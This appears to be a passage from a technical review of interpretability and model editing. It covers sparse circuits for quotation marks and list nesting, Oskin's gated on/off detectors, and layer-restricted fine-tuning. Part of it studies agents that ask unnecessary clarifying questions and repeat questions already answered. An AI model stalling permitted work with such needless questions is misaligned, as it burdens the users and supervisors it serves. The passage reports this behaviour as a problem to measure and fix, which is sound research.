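One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. That leaves 32 to check for side effects, far fewer than the thousands of connections an ordinary neuron has.

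Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict how the model would fail on new inputs. This circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few neuron descriptions have been used to predict such a specific failure.

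The edits were more modest. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and temporarily added it to the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar temporary edit, meant to make it end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

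Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Even in sparse models, some units have several roles, especially on harder tasks.

The small circuits may also describe the full models incorrectly. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found that cutting away the rest of the network can change what the remaining parts do. One unit responded to female names in the cut-down model but to male names in the full one. The search even found a circuit of about 30 units for the nonsense task of completing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one.

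Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. He mostly switched units off by setting them to zero, which may be less faithful than setting them to their average values. An editor should still test a unit in the full model before relying on its role in a circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers support that doesn't depend on small circuits alone. It reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights could be explained one by one, far more than in ordinary models.

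### Training neurons to be on or off

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) changes what a neuron computes instead of how many connections it has. Each unit combines two detectors, A and B, with values between 0 and 1. Some units output A × B, which is high only if both detectors are on. Others output A × (1 − B), which is high if A is on and B is off.

A detector is easier to read if it is clearly on or off, so training adds a penalty of v(1 − v) for each detector's value, v. The penalty is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. On its own it ruined the model, because many detectors became stuck at one value. The reason is that the average penalty equals

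μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the detector's average value. A detector that is on half the time has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. One that is always on has a penalty of 0 − 0 = 0, although it carries no information. Oskin added a second penalty for detectors whose values hardly vary. In the best version, which also let each unit blend in some ordinary neuron behaviour, 78% of the MLP detectors were both decisive and responsive to the input. The model predicted text about as well as an ordinary one of the same size.

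Oskin tested edits by adding a word's vector to a unit's output vector, scaled so that each edit had the same effect where the unit fired. He then measured how much the model's predictions changed where the unit didn't fire. This change was 52 to 184 times smaller than for ordinary neurons in the middle and late layers, but only 1.4 times smaller in the earliest layers.

These ratios overstate how good the new units are for most purposes. Editing a unit's output vector has almost no effect where the unit is truly off. The measure therefore mostly shows that the units switch off properly, and it excludes unwanted changes where they fire. Across all positions, the total disturbance was only about 1.4 times smaller than for ordinary neurons.

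Editing units that were easy to name, because their output vectors clearly favoured recognizable words, tended to cause slightly more disturbance elsewhere. Edits were more likely to be narrow when the unit fired rarely and decisively.

Oskin also installed a new detector in one unit, which fires only when a text mentions both "king" and "France". An ordinary neuron can also do this in some cases, though Oskin writes that it can't. If two signals are each 0 or 1, a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1.5 outputs 0.5 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The gated neurons in most current models also multiply two signals. The new design makes such a combination easier to set up, because one very strong signal can't activate the unit on its own.

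A further penalty discouraged detectors from being active at the same time. Changing one concept had meant editing a group of units, with a median size of 562, but with the penalty, editing one unit was enough, and the disturbance elsewhere fell by roughly a factor of 100. Prediction quality on ordinary text didn't suffer, although fewer detectors met the standard for readability (62%, down from 78%). Oskin warns that a model without shared concepts may be worse at combining them in unfamiliar ways, which he didn't test. All of his results come from single training runs of models with 125 million weights, and applying the design to an existing model requires retraining it.

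### Fine-tuning a few layers or all of them

An editor can restrict fine-tuning to part of a model without needing a description of any unit. *Human Interventions as Labels* compares restricted and unrestricted fine-tuning on the same training data, again to stop agents from asking unnecessary questions. For each model, the researchers found the layers where changing the activations most reliably changed the decision. They trained one adapter on a band of layers around that point and another on all layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the restricted adapter had 3.3 million trainable weights, compared with 15 million for the all-layer adapter.

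They set four conditions for success in advance:

- A simulated supervisor has to step in at most half as often.
- The supervisor's total workload, which counts both watching and stepping in, falls by at least 50%.
- The agent asks at most 10 fewer questions in about 100 cases where the request really is ambiguous.
- Its score on a test of general ability falls by no more than five points.

The third condition matters most because an agent that never asks anything would easily meet the first two. The researchers repeated the whole procedure three times for every model except Gemma.

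| Model | Band of layers: runs passed | All layers: runs passed | Main reason for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | All layers: too few justified questions |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Band: never asked |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Band: too few justified questions |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Band: almost stopped asking in two runs |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Band: workload fell too little |

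Altogether, the restricted adapter passed 4 of 13 runs and the unrestricted one passed 9. Knowing where a decision can be controlled was therefore a poor guide to where to retrain the model. It helped decisively in Qwen, but the researchers' two rules for predicting which models would behave like Qwen both failed when tested on other models.

Results on Gemma suggest why restricting an edit to part of the network can fail. With three layers, the adapter couldn't learn the correction. With 8 to 12 layers, it learned never to ask. It needed 18 of the 26 layers to learn to ask when the request was ambiguous. Learning a new action seems to take less of the network than learning when to use it. Editing a short list of neurons may have the same difficulty, though nobody tested that here.

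Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, found a similar pattern across more kinds of task. They trained adapters on early, middle, late or all layers of Llama 3.1 8B, then measured whether the model had learned the change, carried it over to new cases, and withheld it where it didn't apply. These are their results for two of the five tasks, learning a new word for a known concept and learning a rule about how to respond:

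| Task | Layers trained | Learned | Carried over | Correctly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word | All | 100% | 85% | 40% |
| New word | Early | 97% | 41% | 68% |
| Rule for responding | All | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| Rule for responding | Middle | 88% | 90% | 86% |
| Rule for responding | Late | 93% | 88% | 64% |

Training only the early layers on the new word made the model misapply it less often, but the model also failed to use it in many new cases. New facts showed the same trade-off. Training only the late layers instead of all layers lowered transfer from 82% to 63%, but raised the rate of correctly withholding the fact by 24 percentage points. For the rule, training only the late layers taught the model the action almost as well as training all layers did, but the model was much worse at withholding the action when the rule didn't apply, which resembles Gemma's failure.

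The adapters on all layers had more trainable weights, but most of the patterns remained when Ramnauth and Scassellati equalized the number of weights. They used artificial tasks and didn't test general ability or the effects of many updates. Their results support choosing layers to suit the task and suggest that no single region is best for everything.

### When neurons are the best choice

Anyone planning to edit a model should first check whether changing the prompt would fix the problem. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, in 45% to 67% of cases, three models acting as agents repeated a question that the user had already answered. Adding the agent's own earlier question to the prompt eliminated the repetition in both models where the researchers tried it. Adding instructions doesn't always help, though. Telling Qwen not to ask unnecessary questions made the supervisor step in more often.

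If an edit is necessary, neurons are most attractive when the model is already finished, no SAE exists for it, and nobody can afford to train one. Lacking an SAE may not matter much, since Arora and colleagues found neurons to be as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features. Neurons are also a good choice when there are no labelled examples, as Shone and Dunlap's steering tests showed, whereas an adapter needs training data.

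Neurons also have an advantage over features when the change has to be permanent. An editor can rewrite a neuron's output vector directly, whereas changing a feature in the weights requires a translation step that Chen and colleagues have only partly worked out. A reviewer can also look up which words a new output vector promotes, which is easier than interpreting 3.3 million adapter weights.

All of this helps only if the neuron already fires in roughly the cases where the edit should apply. The six neurons that act after "an" mostly do, so an editor who wants to change what follows that word barely needs to teach the model when to apply the edit. But a neuron that makes an agent ask questions may fire whether or not the request is clear. In that case, weakening it would suppress useful questions along with unnecessary ones.

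The editor could then add a separate condition that determines when the edit applies. In Qwen, the researchers used one probe to judge whether the request was ambiguous and another to predict whether the model was about to ask a question. They changed the activations only when the first probe judged the request clear and the second predicted a question. Failures fell by 74% to 83%, and the agent asked only two to four fewer justified questions out of about 93. The same kind of condition could control a neuron's activation, but the editor would need labelled examples to train the probes, and the probes would have to run whenever the model is in use.
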